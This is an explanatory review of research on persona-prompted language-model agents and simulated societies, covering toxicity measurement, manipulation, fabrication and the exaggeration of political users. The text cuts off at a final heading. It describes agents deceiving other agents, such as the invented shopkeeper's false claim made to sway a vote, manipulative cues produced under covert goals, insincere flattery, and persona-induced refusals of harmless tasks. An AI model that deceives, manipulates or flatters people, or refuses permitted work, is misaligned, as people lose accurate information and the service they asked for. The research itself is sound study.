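# Persona-driven language-model agents in simulated societies: manipulation, toxicity and fabrication

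## What persona-conditioned agents and simulated societies are

A language model is a program trained on very large amounts of text to predict how a piece of text continues. Companies train such models further to answer as a helpful assistant, the character most people meet when they open a chatbot. Anyone who writes to the model can ask for a different character with a persona prompt, which is text placed before a conversation that specifies the character, role or person the model should be. A persona-conditioned agent is a language model acting under such a prompt, usually with a memory and a set of permitted actions. The model that drives the agent is called its underlying model. A simulated society is a group of these agents that researchers place in a shared environment to interact over many turns.

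Interest in these agents comes partly from social science, where experiments on people are expensive, hard to scale and sometimes unethical. *From Individual to Society* (Mou, Ding and colleagues, 2024) sorts the resulting work into simulations of single people, small groups with a task, and whole societies. Well-known societies include Smallville, a town of 25 agents built for *Generative Agents* (Park, Morris and colleagues, 2023), and Emergence World, in which five towns were left to run for fifteen days (*Emergence World*; Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026). Some published accounts report that such agents insult, threaten, deceive and invent facts, while others describe agents so polite that they are dull.

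### From a language model to an agent

A language model only returns text, so other software has to turn that text into actions. *The Rise and Potential of Large Language Model Based Agents* (Xi, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes an agent as a brain (the model) joined to perception and action. Mou and colleagues divide it more finely into profile, memory, planning and action.

The persona sits in the profile. Chen, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Design Guideline for RPA Evaluation*, reviewed 122 papers on role-playing agents and found six kinds of material in their personas: demographic details, psychological traits, beliefs and values, skills, social relationships, and a history of past activity. The amount varies from one sentence to the log of a two-hour interview. An invented card of the usual length might read:

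> Nora Hale, 58, owns the only hardware shop in a small town. She is proud, quick-witted and slow to forgive. She suspects that Tomas, the baker, told people she overcharges. She wants the town to vote against longer opening hours on the square.

In one turn, the program sends the underlying model Nora's card and a description of what she can perceive: it is Tuesday morning, she is on the square, and Ines, standing nearby, has just said she hasn't decided how to vote. The input also includes a few entries from Nora's memory, such as last week's quarrel with Tomas, and then the list of permitted actions, such as walking somewhere, speaking to someone nearby, writing in a diary, or giving and taking money. The model returns one action, which is to tell Ines that the bakery failed its hygiene inspection and that Tomas wants longer hours to pay the fine. The program checks that Ines is within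 earshot, delivers the sentence, and records the event in both agents' memories. On the next turn, Nora's sentence is part of what Ines perceives.

Memory needs a selection rule, because after a few days an agent's history is longer than the model can usefully read. Park and colleagues gave every stored event a score:

*score = recency + importance + relevance*

The program scores each memory on recency, importance and relevance, with each term rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Recency is multiplied by 0.995 for every simulated hour since the program last retrieved the memory, so before rescaling it is about 0.89 after a day and 0.43 after a week. Importance is a rating from 1 to 10 that the language model assigns when the event happens. Relevance measures how close the memory is in meaning to the present situation. The highest-scoring memories go into the prompt. When the importance ratings of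 recent events add up to more than 150, the model writes general conclusions about them, which the program stores as further memories.

A quarrel can therefore affect an agent's behavior for a long time. Each time the agent retrieves a memory of it, that memory counts as recent again, and a conclusion such as "Tomas cannot be trusted" may return to the prompt long after the events behind it have stopped appearing there. Park and colleagues caution that verbs for human behavior are only shorthand when applied to agents and don't imply real agency.

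The actions available to agents limit what can go wrong. Agents that can only post messages can misbehave only through what they write. In Emergence World, Akkil and colleagues gave agents more than 120 tools, ranging from voting and hugging to punching, theft and arson.

### Manipulation, toxicity and fabrication

Nora's remark to Ines is a problem even though it contains no insult, because nothing in Nora's memory mentions an inspection and the remark is meant to sway a vote.

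Manipulation means influencing another agent through deceit, pressure or the exploitation of a weakness instead of honest reasons, though philosophers have not agreed on a definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) groups most accounts by whether they treat manipulation as bypassing reason, as trickery or as pressure, but these accounts don't fit some ordinary cases. Defining manipulation as hidden influence, for instance, excludes nagging and guilt trips, which the target almost always notices.

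Manipulation is most easily confused with honest persuasion. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, distinguishes the two by how they engage the target's reasoning. Rational persuasion offers relevant facts and succeeds only if they withstand the target's scrutiny, whereas manipulation bypasses or weakens that scrutiny. Nora could have sought the same vote honestly by arguing that longer hours would force small shops to hire staff they cannot afford. Researchers still disagree about where legitimate influence ends, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). These definitions are also hard to apply in simulated societies because they were written for human targets, and Ines, like Nora, is a language model. A study can record Nora's attempt and the change in Ines's vote, but it is unclear what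 it would mean to bypass Ines's reason.

Toxicity is insulting, hateful or threatening language. Jigsaw, the Google subsidiary behind the most widely used toxicity classifier, defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to drive people out of a discussion. The second condition should exclude speech that is rude but harmless, such as swearing among friends or a slur reclaimed by the people it targeted. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) points out that, in practice, Jigsaw's labelling scheme let annotators mark a comment as toxic for rudeness alone.

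Fabrication is stating invented facts as true, with or without intent to deceive. Much of the literature calls it hallucination, which *Agentic Large Language Models, a survey* (Plaat, van Duijn and colleagues, 2025) explains as answers that look good but are factually incorrect. Personas complicate this definition because they are themselves invented. If Nora says she opened her shop in 1991 and her card gives no date, the model has added a detail to its character, as an actor might, and any observer knows it is playing a part. A claim about the inspection is different because the simulation either contains that event or does not, and Ines may base her vote on the claim. A claim is fabrication only if it contradicts or has no basis in the simulation's records or the real world, and is made in a setting where it passes for true.

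### How researchers count the failures

Toxicity classifiers, the cheapest measurement tool, give a piece of text a score between 0 and 1. For most of the past decade, the standard one was Jigsaw's free service, Perspective. Hartmann and colleagues argue that its score tracks neither severity nor agreement among annotators, so it should not be read as the share of readers who would find a text toxic. Many users read it that way. *Polarized Patterns of Language Toxicity and Sentiment of Debunking Posts* (2025), for example, takes a score of 0.7 to mean that seven in ten people would find the comment toxic. Jigsaw also normalised the score on a test set in which half the comments were toxic, a proportion far from that of ordinary conversation. A change in the average from 0.1 to 0.2 may be real, but it does not mean that twice as many people would take offence.

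Perspective scores each text without information about the speaker or the audience, so it misses contempt that depends on background knowledge. *Lost in Moderation* (2025) found that commercial moderation services rely heavily on words that name a group, so they flag harmless sentences with these words and miss hostile sentences without them. Hartmann and colleagues add that Perspective over-flags African-American English, and that it scored an abusive Hindi word 0.10 but the same insult in English 0.97. These biases seriously confound persona studies, because a persona that calls for a dialect or group identity can raise the score without making the text more hostile. Perspective also scores only the first 501 characters, so the rest of an agent's long post goes unscored.

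Perspective API scores from different dates are also unsafe to compare, because Jigsaw retrained the model without version numbers. When researchers rescored a standard set of prompts, the number that counted as toxic fell by 49 per cent. The service closes on 31 December 2026, according to Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, and after that nobody will be able to recompute the published scores. Detoxify, the main open alternative, was trained on Jigsaw's data and reflects the same definition of toxicity.

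Human annotators can follow irony and context. Chen and colleagues describe annotators' judgments as insightful but costly, hard to scale and subjective. In contested cases, annotators' backgrounds and beliefs affect what they label toxic. A simulated society that runs for days produces more text than a team can read, so annotators usually see samples, which may miss a deception that unfolds over a week.

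Many studies therefore use a second language model as judge. Akbulut and colleagues used theirs to look for eight manipulative cues, including appeals to guilt or fear, false promises and false urgency. They tested the judge against human labels on 499 model responses. The labels validated it only for conversations about public policy, so they reported cue rates for that domain alone. The judge found cues in 30.3 per cent of responses when they instructed the model to use them, and in 8.8 per cent when they gave it a covert goal but no such instruction. Both rates rose when simulated users replaced real people, which is a reason for caution about any rate from a society made entirely of models. Frequent cues did not reliably predict that participants would change their minds, so cue rates do not measure whether manipulation succeeds.

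Because the program running a simulated society records events, researchers can check what agents say against what happened, which is seldom possible in ordinary life. Before Park and colleagues counted an agent as knowing a piece of news, they searched its memory for the conversation in which it had heard the news. Akkil and colleagues had a model judge screen the logged actions for deception, then compared its flags with account balances, votes and past events. In one town, the judge raised 28 flags, of which the records confirmed 12 and refuted 7. The other 9 concerned stories that could not be checked against the records. Across the towns, some of the false alarms involved agents that had truthfully reported a theft or a fire. However, records cannot establish whether a remark was a guilt trip, and checking only flagged lines misses every lie that the judge did not flag.

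### What "unchecked" can mean

Writers use "unchecked" to describe quite different arrangements. In some runs, the prompt contains a persona and a list of actions but no rules, so nothing forbids theft or abuse. In others, the prompt states rules that nobody enforces. Emergence World had a constitution and a police station, but reporting a crime had no effect, as Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026) note in *Guardrails Between Agents*, which tests an enforcement protocol they designed. Elsewhere, the word means only that no human is watching, although software may still block forbidden acts.

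How a simulation sets its limits determines what can be concluded from a failure. An agent that steals has broken a written rule only if its prompt forbids theft. A single simulation can also combine enforced and unenforced limits. Emergence World's program rejected any vote cast away from the town hall, but its ban on arson existed only as text. The most important runs for studying persona prompts are those in which no moderator, enforced rule or human corrects the agents, although their prompts may forbid some actions and people may read the logs afterwards.

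### The comparisons a claim of drift needs

Persona drift has two meanings. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) defines it as a growing departure from the assigned role, while *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) uses it for movement away from the personality that the model's provider intended. The same change can be drift under the first definition and the reverse under the second. For example, an agent with an abusive persona that slowly turns courteous has left its role and returned to its default character. Both papers cite an experiment that found significant drift within eight rounds of conversation.

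To show that a persona makes agents worse over time, a study needs the same model without the persona, in the same surroundings, and the same agent at the start of the run. Let *F(p, t)* be the share of an agent's messages that fail at turn *t* under persona *p*, and *F(0, t)* the share for the same model with no persona. Then:

- The persona's effect at the outset is *F(p, 1) − F(0, 1)*.
- The growth over the run is *F(p, t) − F(p, 1)*.
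- The part of the growth that goes with the persona is *[F(p, t) − F(p, 1)] − [F(0, t) − F(0, 1)]*.

Suppose the rate rises over a run from 12 to 20 per cent with the persona and from 2 to 9 per cent without it. The persona then accounts for ten points at the first turn but only one of the eight points of growth. The other seven appear without any persona, so they must come from the model, the length of the run or the presence of other agents. Runs with identical settings can diverge, so each figure should be an average over several runs.

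Showing that agents behave worse than people requires a comparison with real people in the same situation. The average toxicity of a simulated political forum means little without the average for the forum it imitates, scored by the same version of the same classifier. Park and colleagues came close to this kind of comparison in their own field by asking crowdworkers to write answers in an agent's voice and ranking those answers against the agent's own.

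*SPASM* (2026) offers a way to take the measurement at the start of the run. The model answers a fixed set of questions about the persona before the conversation begins, and answers them again before each later turn in a separate call that does not affect the conversation. The method then computes how far the answers have moved in meaning. This detects changes in how the model describes its character, but these questions cannot replace a count of what the agent does, because the model may keep describing Nora correctly while Nora treats Ines steadily worse.

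Failures present from the first turn suggest that the prompt asked for them or that the model associates them with the character. If failures grow over time, they need a cause that accumulates, such as stored grudges, a lengthening conversation or the example of other agents. Akkil and colleagues plot the running total of crimes, which can obscure this difference because the total keeps rising even when the number of crimes per day stays the same.

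## ChatGPT given famous and generic personas: the first toxicity measurements

The first large study of toxicity under persona prompts tested a chatbot answering one request at a time, not a simulated society. Deshpande, Murahari and colleagues (2023), in *Toxicity in ChatGPT*, collected 504,450 outputs from gpt-3.5-turbo, the ChatGPT model of March 2023, while it played 90 personas.

They put each persona in the system message, the text developers use to set a model's behavior for a whole conversation. There they instructed the model to speak exactly like a certain person, copying that person's style and word choice. Sixty-nine of the personas were public figures, including dictators, politicians, journalists and athletes. Twelve were ordinary names with a country, such as "Yumi from Japan". The other nine were generic: "a good person", "a normal person" and seven unpleasant ones, such as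 "a terrible person". For the public figures, the model received only a name, unlike agents that imitate real users from their posts.

The model had two tasks. In one, it commented on 123 subjects, including countries, religions, races, professions and plain words such as "singing", giving five replies for each pairing of persona and subject. In the other, it continued 2,000 sentence openings taken from the web, spread evenly from harmless to very toxic. Perspective scored the toxicity of the replies and continuations. Deshpande and colleagues tried six wordings of the comment prompt, from "Say something good about" to "Say something toxic about", but most of their published figures come from "Say something bad about".

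| Persona | Toxicity of comments | Share of requests answered | Toxicity of continued sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.09 |
| A good person | 0.06 | 0.17 | 0.09 |
| A normal person | 0.14 | 0.38 | 0.11 |
| A terrible person | 0.64 | 0.94 | 0.49 |
| Businesspeople (average) | 0.15 | 0.52 | 0.11 |
| Dictators (average) | 0.40 | 0.86 | 0.16 |
| Nelson Mandela | 0.13 | 0.42 | 0.11 |
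| Richard Nixon | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.13 |

The increase from 0.11 to 0.64 is the sixfold rise the study is known for. Public figures differed almost as widely as the generic characters. To see why, Deshpande and colleagues asked an older OpenAI model how likely each persona was to be "good" or "bad", and the ratings correlated with toxicity at 0.7. A famous name therefore works like a short character description, which the model fills in with what its training data associates with that person.

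The effects were smaller when the model continued sentences. "A terrible person" still scored five times the default, but Nixon scored only slightly above it. Part of the contrast comes from the method, since the comment scores record the worst of five replies and the continuation scores record only one. It may also be that a famous name mostly changes how the model responds when invited to speak ill of something. The classifier, Perspective, could account for some of the differences between personas too, because it is known to over-flag African-American English. Scores roughly tripled when the model played the boxer Muhammad Ali, and the published sample for that persona is full of "ain't".

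### Refusals, maxima and averages

Deshpande and colleagues report toxicity and the probability of responding separately, without multiplying them. They counted a reply as a refusal if it contained a stock phrase, such as an opening apology or a mention of being a language model. They scored the toxicity of the remaining replies and kept the highest score for each pairing of persona and subject.

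Suppose a persona receives the same request about accountants five times. The model refuses twice, and its three answers score 0.10, 0.20 and 0.70.

- The probability of responding is 3/5, or 0.6.
- The reported toxicity is the maximum, 0.70.
- The average answer scores 0.33.
- The average per request, with refusals counted as zero, is 0.6 × 0.33 = 0.20.

A user should expect a toxicity score of 0.20 from a single request but will eventually see 0.70 by continuing to ask. Multiplying the two reported numbers would give 0.42, which describes neither case.

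The sixfold figure understates how much more hostile text a user saw, because it leaves out the fall in refusals. The default model answered 13 per cent of the requests, while "a terrible person" answered 94 per cent. The figure also overstates how much more toxic the individual answers were, because it compares maximum scores, and a maximum tends to grow with the number of answers. At those rates, five requests yield less than one answer on average from the default model and nearly five from the hostile persona, so some of the gap between 0.11 and 0.64 would appear even if individual answers were equally toxic.

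An average over personas can also hide a few very toxic ones. Ten agents who all score 0.20 have the same average as a group in which nine score 0.15 and one scores 0.64, but only the second group contains an agent who abuses the others. The measurements were similarly skewed. Under the neutral wording "Say something about", the average over personas was 0.17, yet more than 8 per cent of replies scored above 0.5 and the worst reached 0.90. Seven of the 90 personas (7.8 per cent) were openly unpleasant by description. They could have produced most of the replies above 0.5, in which case the typical persona was a good deal milder than the average suggests.

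Toxicity also varied with the subject of a comment. Averaged over all personas, remarks about sexual orientations scored 0.33 and remarks about races 0.22. Among races, scores ranged from 0.10 for Africans to 0.29 for Northern Europeans, the reverse of the usual pattern of abuse online. Deshpande and colleagues suspect the cause is the human feedback that companies use to train models to be polite, which may have covered some groups more thoroughly than others.

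### Chinese models and the choice of baseline

Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Chinese Large Language Models*, translated most of these personas and ran them on Qwen, Ernie, DeepSeek and Hunyuan. They collected about 1.48 million outputs on 240 social groups and divided each generic persona's toxicity score by the default score for the same group and wording. When the prompt asked for a toxic remark, "a hateful person" raised Qwen's score to about 9.4 times the default, and "a nasty person" raised DeepSeek's to more than ten times. Hunyuan refused most often, and its scores typically stayed between 1 and 1.3 times the default even with strongly negative personas. The largest ratio was in Ernie, where "a dreadful person" scored more than 40 times the default when asked to say something good.

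That last ratio is large mostly because Ernie's default score was close to zero. A fortyfold rise from 0.005 to 0.20 adds 0.195, which is less than the 0.30 added by a fourfold rise from 0.10 to 0.40. Liu and colleagues also estimated the absolute increase for each category of persona. DeepSeek was the most sensitive of the four models by that measure, with early rulers such as Julius Caesar and Attila adding nearly 0.40.

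The persona "a good person" had almost no effect on toxicity in any of the models. "A normal person" raised it moderately, and had also raised it slightly in ChatGPT. One possible explanation is that the default assistant is more polite than most people, so giving it even a bland human role makes its output less restrained.

Refusals were less dependable than a single trial would suggest. Over ten identical requests, Qwen's refusal rate fell from about 30 per cent to below 20, and Hunyuan's from nearly 50 to just above 30. The model kept no memory between requests, so earlier requests could not influence later ones. Refusal is partly random, and in their main results Liu and colleagues counted a prompt as refused only if every attempt failed. Under such a rule, extra attempts can only lower the rate. This matters for simulated societies, where an agent may have hundreds of chances to insult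 the same neighbor.

The models also refused more often for some targets than others, most often when the subject was race, religion, disability or sexual orientation, and seldom when it was age or education. As "a nasty person", DeepSeek made some of its most toxic remarks about younger sisters (0.92) and middle-school pupils (0.86). Safety training appears to cover protected groups better than family and neighbors, whom agents in a simulated town mostly talk about.

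### Personality traits instead of names

A famous persona combines politics, period and manner of speech, so it is hard to tell what raised the toxicity score. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Personality Traits on LLM Bias and Toxicity*, varied one trait at a time. They used HEXACO, a scheme from psychology with six traits: honesty-humility, emotionality, extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness and openness to experience. For each trait they wrote one prompt describing a high scorer and one describing a low scorer. On a personality questionnaire, the prompts moved the models' answers in the intended direction. The models then completed 1,199 sentence openings chosen because they tend to draw toxic replies.

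Agreeableness had the largest effect. With low agreeableness, GPT-4o-mini's average toxicity rose from 0.13 to 0.33, Llama 3.1's from 0.21 to 0.32 and Qwen2.5's from 0.26 to 0.37. High agreeableness cut all three by more than half. Nora, the shopkeeper on the sample card earlier, is slow to forgive, which HEXACO counts as part of low agreeableness. A designer could therefore cause this rise with a trait like hers, without writing anything hostile.

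Most of the other prompts made the models *less* toxic. In Llama, 11 of the 12 trait descriptions lowered the score, including several unflattering ones. So the presence of a persona does not raise toxicity by itself, and the content of the persona decides the direction. (Persona vectors, which are directions in a model's internal activations that correspond to character traits, offer a way to study the same changes from inside.)

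Toxicity scores can miss insincere flattery. Giving GPT-4o-mini a persona low in honesty-humility, which describes someone insincere and self-serving, raised the share of positive replies from 35 to 82 per cent and slightly lowered toxicity, because the model turned to flattery. Given an opening about people who criticize the speaker, it called such a critic an "absolute genius". Insincere praise can be used to manipulate people, but a study that relied on Perspective alone would record it as an improvement.

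### Wrong answers from ordinary identities

Persona prompts can also do harm without producing rude language. In *Bias Runs Deep*, Gupta, Shrivastava and colleagues (2023) gave four models 19 ordinary identities, such as "a religious person", "a woman" or "a physically-disabled person", and set them 24 tests of knowledge and reasoning, with "a human" as the baseline persona. None of the 19 identities justifies a lower score in mathematics or law.

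ChatGPT did worse with most of the personas. As a physically disabled person, it scored 33 per cent lower on average than as an able-bodied one, with a significant gap on 23 of the 24 tests. When it played a religious person, its accuracy in college chemistry fell by 69 per cent. When asked directly, it denied that disability has anything to do with mathematical ability.

In 58 per cent of the disabled persona's errors, the model declined to answer, often citing the disability. The rest were ordinary mistakes that a reader would have no reason to attribute to the persona. To isolate these, Gupta and colleagues compared pairs of personas only on questions that the model had answered under both. On college mathematics, the Trump-supporter persona still scored 39 per cent below the Obama-supporter persona. Telling the model to avoid stereotypes barely helped. Making the persona an expert, for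 instance "a physically disabled historian", helped a good deal, but it requires knowing the task beforehand.

The paper's most quoted figure is that 80 per cent of the personas showed bias in the June 2023 version of ChatGPT. The figure for GPT-4-Turbo was 42 per cent. Both are weaker evidence than the consistent losses of the disabled and religious personas, because one significant drop was enough to count as bias and each persona had 24 chances to produce one.

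### Whether the model was only following the prompt

A model told to speak exactly like Adolf Hitler and then to say something bad about a country is following instructions when it produces something hateful. An actor who did the same would be praised. On this view, Deshpande and colleagues measured obedience to a request for abuse, and the sixfold rise in toxicity is little evidence of what persona prompts do when nobody wants abuse.

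The objection holds for the 0.64 figure, because both the character and the request were hostile and a courteous reply would have followed neither instruction. The results under the neutral wording only partly answer the objection, since the sample still included the unpleasant personas. The differences between targets are harder to explain this way. A prompt for "a nasty person" contains no instruction to be nastier about Northern Europeans than about Africans, so that difference must have come from the model.

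Gupta and colleagues provide the better reply, because they didn't prompt the model for hostility or error. One of their three prompts did tell it to mirror the persona's "knowledge and abilities", which invites a guess about what those abilities are, but the model supplied a false belief about disabled people that appeared nowhere in the prompt. This result is more awkward for anyone building a simulated society, because it is hard to foresee what a model will associate with a word like "religious", whereas a designer can simply delete "terrible" from a character card.

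### Models of 2025 and 2026

Evidence from later models supports a weaker and less uniform effect. In *No for Some, Yes for Others*, Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues (2025) gave 16 openly available models 15 identities of the kind Gupta and colleagues had used, and counted refusals of harmless tasks. With a persona, Llama 2 13B refused to rate the offensiveness of a text 87 per cent of the time, compared with 0.1 per cent for the much newer Llama 3.2 3B. Refusals fell similarly in the Qwen family. In the Gemma family they rose, from 0.2 per cent in the original 7B model to 13 per cent in Gemma 2 9B. Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues conclude that earlier work overestimated the effect of personas and that the choice of model and task matters more. They counted only refusals, though, so their result does not show whether the hidden reasoning errors have also disappeared.

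Playing a fictional character still makes a model less safe at the start of a conversation. Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Personas?*, gave seven models eight such roles, including the vampire Lestat and the computer HAL 9000, and inserted requests like "How do I kill my neighbor?" at different points in dialogues of over 100 rounds. The characters at first complied with unsafe requests more often than the default model, but they refused more as the dialogue went on, until they behaved much like the default. In the notation of the previous section, the persona's initial effect was positive and the growth was negative. The gap between character and default was smaller in larger models, though even Gemini 2.5 Flash still had one. The user's side of these dialogues was scripted, so no other agent could provoke or reward the character.

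Two papers differ on how much a persona can change a model's behavior. In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026), GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and Qwen3 answered a questionnaire about moral values while playing eight toxic characters. Their answers were low in care and fairness, so these models will still adopt a toxic role, at least on a questionnaire. *Persona Prompting as a Lens on LLM Social Reasoning* (2026) reports that on sensitive material such as hate speech, personas changed the labels models assigned but could not override the reasoning pattern left by safety training.

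An effect found in one model may not carry over to another. In *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured how 57 attributes shifted small open models' answers to two-way choices. They then used the way training had changed these shifts in one model to predict the shifts in another. In 42 such transfers, this method never did significantly better than a single scaling factor fitted to the new model. Rewording the prompt also made earlier measurements less useful. The study did not concern toxicity, but its result is a good reason not to apply numbers from ChatGPT in March 2023 to a model of 2026.

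### Villains that shout instead of scheming

Some recent models seem too well-behaved to play a bad character properly. Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Too Good to be Bad*, had 18 model versions play 800 characters from fiction, 200 at each of four moral levels. A judge model deducted between one and five points for each lapse from the character. Yi and colleagues turned the deductions into a score:

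*S = 5 − 0.5D − 0.1M + 0.15T*

Here *D* is the sum of all deductions, *M* is the largest single deduction, and *T* is the number of turns the character spoke, which adjusts for the extra chances to make mistakes in longer performances. Scores averaged 3.21 for moral paragons, 3.14 for flawed but good characters, 2.71 for egoists and 2.62 for villains. The drop from flawed but good characters to egoists was much larger than the drop from egoists to villains. General ability did not predict how well a model played villains. GLM-4.6 scored highest, at 2.96, while Claude Opus 4.1, a stronger chatbot by user ratings, scored 2.48. The *Hermes 4 Technical Report* (2025) describes an extreme case in which GPT-5, asked for two supervillains plotting to take over the United States, wrote a comic scene about conquering the "United Snacks of Americrunch".

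Yi and colleagues attribute the weakness to safety training, which discourages deceit and selfishness. Their trait scores do not fully fit that explanation, because judges penalized portrayals of loyal characters at least as heavily as portrayals of manipulative ones, and safety training would hardly discourage loyalty.

These failures are also less reassuring about toxicity than the title implies. In a scene where two scheming rulers should have probed each other for weaknesses, Claude Opus 4.1 had them trade insults and physical threats instead. It lost marks for portraying the villains poorly, but a toxicity classifier would probably rate the scene as highly toxic. Models that behave this way would make the agents in a simulated society more openly abusive and less skilled at deception than their character cards specify.

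## Agents that imitate real political users on X

An agent that imitates a real person can be compared with what that person wrote, whereas a model playing a dictator or "a terrible person" has no correct level of toxicity to match. Nudo, Pandolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Exaggeration in LLM Social Agents*, made this comparison for users of X, formerly Twitter. From a public collection of 21 million interactions about the 2024 US presidential election, they selected 1,186 users with at least 50 posts each. Language models then replied to the same posts as these users, and the users' own 3,893 replies served as the baseline.

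Nudo and colleagues tested a large and a small model from each of three families: Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemma 3, two Mistral models, and two DeepSeek models. Each model wrote one reply of at most 100 characters, under two conditions. In the zero-shot condition, the prompt gave only a number for the user's political leaning, from −1 (left) to 1 (right). In the few-shot condition, it gave the username, the biography and 30 of the user's past posts, but no political label. The agents never interacted, so they could not have influenced each other's replies.

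### Scoring a reply against the user's politics

A classifier labelled each post as pro-Republican (+1), pro-Democratic (−1) or neutral (0). Nudo and colleagues averaged these scores over 50 of a user's earlier posts. An average above 0.25 made the user a Republican (*C* = 1), one below −0.25 made the user a Democrat (*C* = −1), and anything between counted as neutral (*C* = 0). A reply with score *s* then has a loss:

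*loss = |C − s| / 2*

Ideological consistency is one minus the average loss. Take an invented user, Dale, whose past posts average 0.5, so that *C* = 1. He and an agent that imitates him answer the same four posts:

| Subject of the post | Dale's reply | Loss | Agent's reply | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The border | "Trump will sort this out." (+1) | 0 | "Only Trump can secure our border!" (+1) | 0 |
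| A televised debate | "What time does it start?" (0) | 0.5 | "Trump will crush her tonight!" (+1) | 0 |
| Insulin prices | "Harris has my support on this." (−1) | 1 | "Harris made this mess. Vote Trump!" (+1) | 0 |
| Groceries | "I'm voting Trump over eggs alone." (+1) | 0 | "Bring back Trump prices!" (+1) | 0 |

Dale's consistency is 1 − 1.5/4, or 0.625, while the agent's is 1, so the agent's replies fit Dale's politics more consistently than Dale's own do. A good copy should therefore match the human's score, and a higher score suggests that the agent exaggerates the user's politics. The scale is narrower for neutral users. Their loss can't exceed 0.5, so their consistency is at least 0.5 even if every reply is partisan.

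### From bland replies to partisan ones

Most models did not reliably take the user's side when given only the number. About 45 per cent of DeepSeek's replies for Republican users were pro-Republican, and adding the biography and past posts raised this to 95 per cent. But for neutral users, the same addition reduced the share of neutral replies from 71 to 13 per cent. By the formula above, that lowers consistency for this group from about 0.86 to 0.57, close to the minimum.

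Humans wrote neutral replies 48 per cent of the time, compared with 8 per cent for the larger DeepSeek model in the few-shot condition. Nearly all of the difference went to pro-Democratic replies. Humans wrote 782 of these, while the few-shot agents wrote between 1,640 and 2,527, depending on the model. All six models wrote fewer pro-Republican replies than the humans, who wrote 1,234. Nudo and colleagues conclude that models caricature right-leaning users more than left-leaning ones. If so, the caricature must be in the wording of the replies, because the agents took the Republican side less often than real users did.

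The larger Gemini model was an exception. It was often partisan even when given only the number, but when given past posts, it kept 36 per cent of its replies neutral and came closest to the users' actual politics.

Parts of the design probably enlarged the gap. The classifier called a post neutral unless it explicitly supported a side, so a scornful human post that named no one could still count as neutral. The 100-character limit, which more than a quarter of the human replies exceeded, left the agents little room to qualify what they said. The past posts also came from a collection about the election, which made every user seem to talk about little else. Nudo and colleagues concede that users' general posting histories might have led to different results.

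In one example of the agents' errors, Gemma imitated a user replying to a post that scolded people who refused to vote for Biden. The real user had warned against voting for him. Gemma opened with "Exactly!", as though it agreed with the post, and then attacked the radical left and "Sleepy Joe". The slogans suited the user, but the reply made no sense as an answer to the post.

Access to a user's past posts increased emoji use in five of the six models but mostly reduced hashtag use. In DeepSeek's pro-Republican replies, the share with a hashtag fell from 81 to 60 per cent, still far above the human 5 per cent. Among pro-Democratic replies, 13 per cent of those written by humans contained an emoji and 4 per cent a hashtag. When the larger Mistral model had past posts, about half of its pro-Democratic replies contained an emoji and about half a hashtag. DeepSeek used the rainbow emoji nearly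 20 times as often as humans did.

### Toxicity

Nudo and colleagues counted a reply as toxic if Perspective scored it above 0.6. About 5 per cent of the human replies were toxic by this measure. Every model wrote few toxic replies when the prompt gave only the user's political leaning. Toxicity rose when the prompt also included the user's past posts, and both Google models then exceeded the human share. Nudo and colleagues also plot the shares by party, but they discuss the differences between models and do not quantify any gap between Democrats and Republicans.

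The researchers also ranked each few-shot reply by toxicity against the 30 posts in its prompt. A reply at least as toxic as 24 of those posts is at the 80th percentile. If replies had the same distribution of toxicity as the user's own posts, they would average about the 50th percentile, and about 1 in 31 would reach the 100th, meaning it was at least as toxic as every post in the prompt. Nearly all the models' replies tended to rank above the 50th percentile. Those from the Google models, especially the small one, had a sharp peak at the 100th.

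If most of a user's posts score below 0.05 for toxicity, a reply scoring 0.10 can reach a high percentile without offending anyone. The larger Mistral and DeepSeek models could therefore score above their users' normal level without writing many toxic replies. People may also be ruder when they reply to political posts than in their other writing. The percentiles cover only generated replies, so they cannot separate this effect from exaggeration by the models. The comparison with the human figure of 5 per cent is better evidence because the models and the humans answered the same posts.

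Measuring toxicity with a language model instead of Perspective would introduce another problem. In *"You" Is Not Toxic*, Yue (2026) found that such models mistake addressing someone as "you" for toxicity. When Haiku did the labelling, measured toxicity rose by 0.93 percentage points with each level of thread depth, whereas human labels showed a slight decline. A language model would therefore overstate the toxicity of an agent that argues with people directly.

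Other studies differ on whether models produce too much toxicity or too little. *Do Social Patterns Hold in Synthetic Data?* (2026) compared real cyberbullying dialogues with generated ones and found GPT much too mild, Grok much too harsh and Llama closest to the human level. *The Collective Turing Test* (2025), which asked people to tell real Reddit threads from generated ones, reports that models are limited in simulating toxic or emotional behavior and that participants often noticed that the artificial users agreed too much. Excess toxicity therefore depends on the model and the prompt, which is consistent with Nudo and colleagues' own results.

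### Why more detail might make a copy more extreme

Nudo and colleagues call the pattern generative exaggeration, meaning that the model systematically amplifies a person's salient traits beyond what the person shows. They attribute it to training, in which the model learns to give extra weight to slogans and partisan labels because these strongly predict the words around them.

Suppose Dale uses a slogan in one post out of five. Anyone could have written the other four, so the slogan is the best clue to who he is. A model that tries to make every reply recognizably Dale's will use it far more often than he does. A prompt with thirty of his posts makes his slogans easy to find, unlike a prompt with only a number, so the richer prompt can produce a copy that is easier to recognize but also more extreme.

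This is a hypothesis, since the experiment did not examine the models' internals or change their training. The two conditions also differ in the kind of information they give as well as the amount, because one gives only a label and the other only text. Two other studies are consistent with it, as both found that simulations exaggerated human tendencies. In *Evaluating Online Moderation Via LLM-Powered Counterfactual Simulations* (2025), less agreeable users were more toxic, but the correlation was −0.18 among real users and −0.32 among simulated ones. In *Overstating Attitudes, Ignoring Networks*, Choi, Young and Ferrara (2026) found that simulated respondents' belief in misinformation depended too much on their attitudes and behavior and very little on whom they knew.

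### Taking political statements out of the persona

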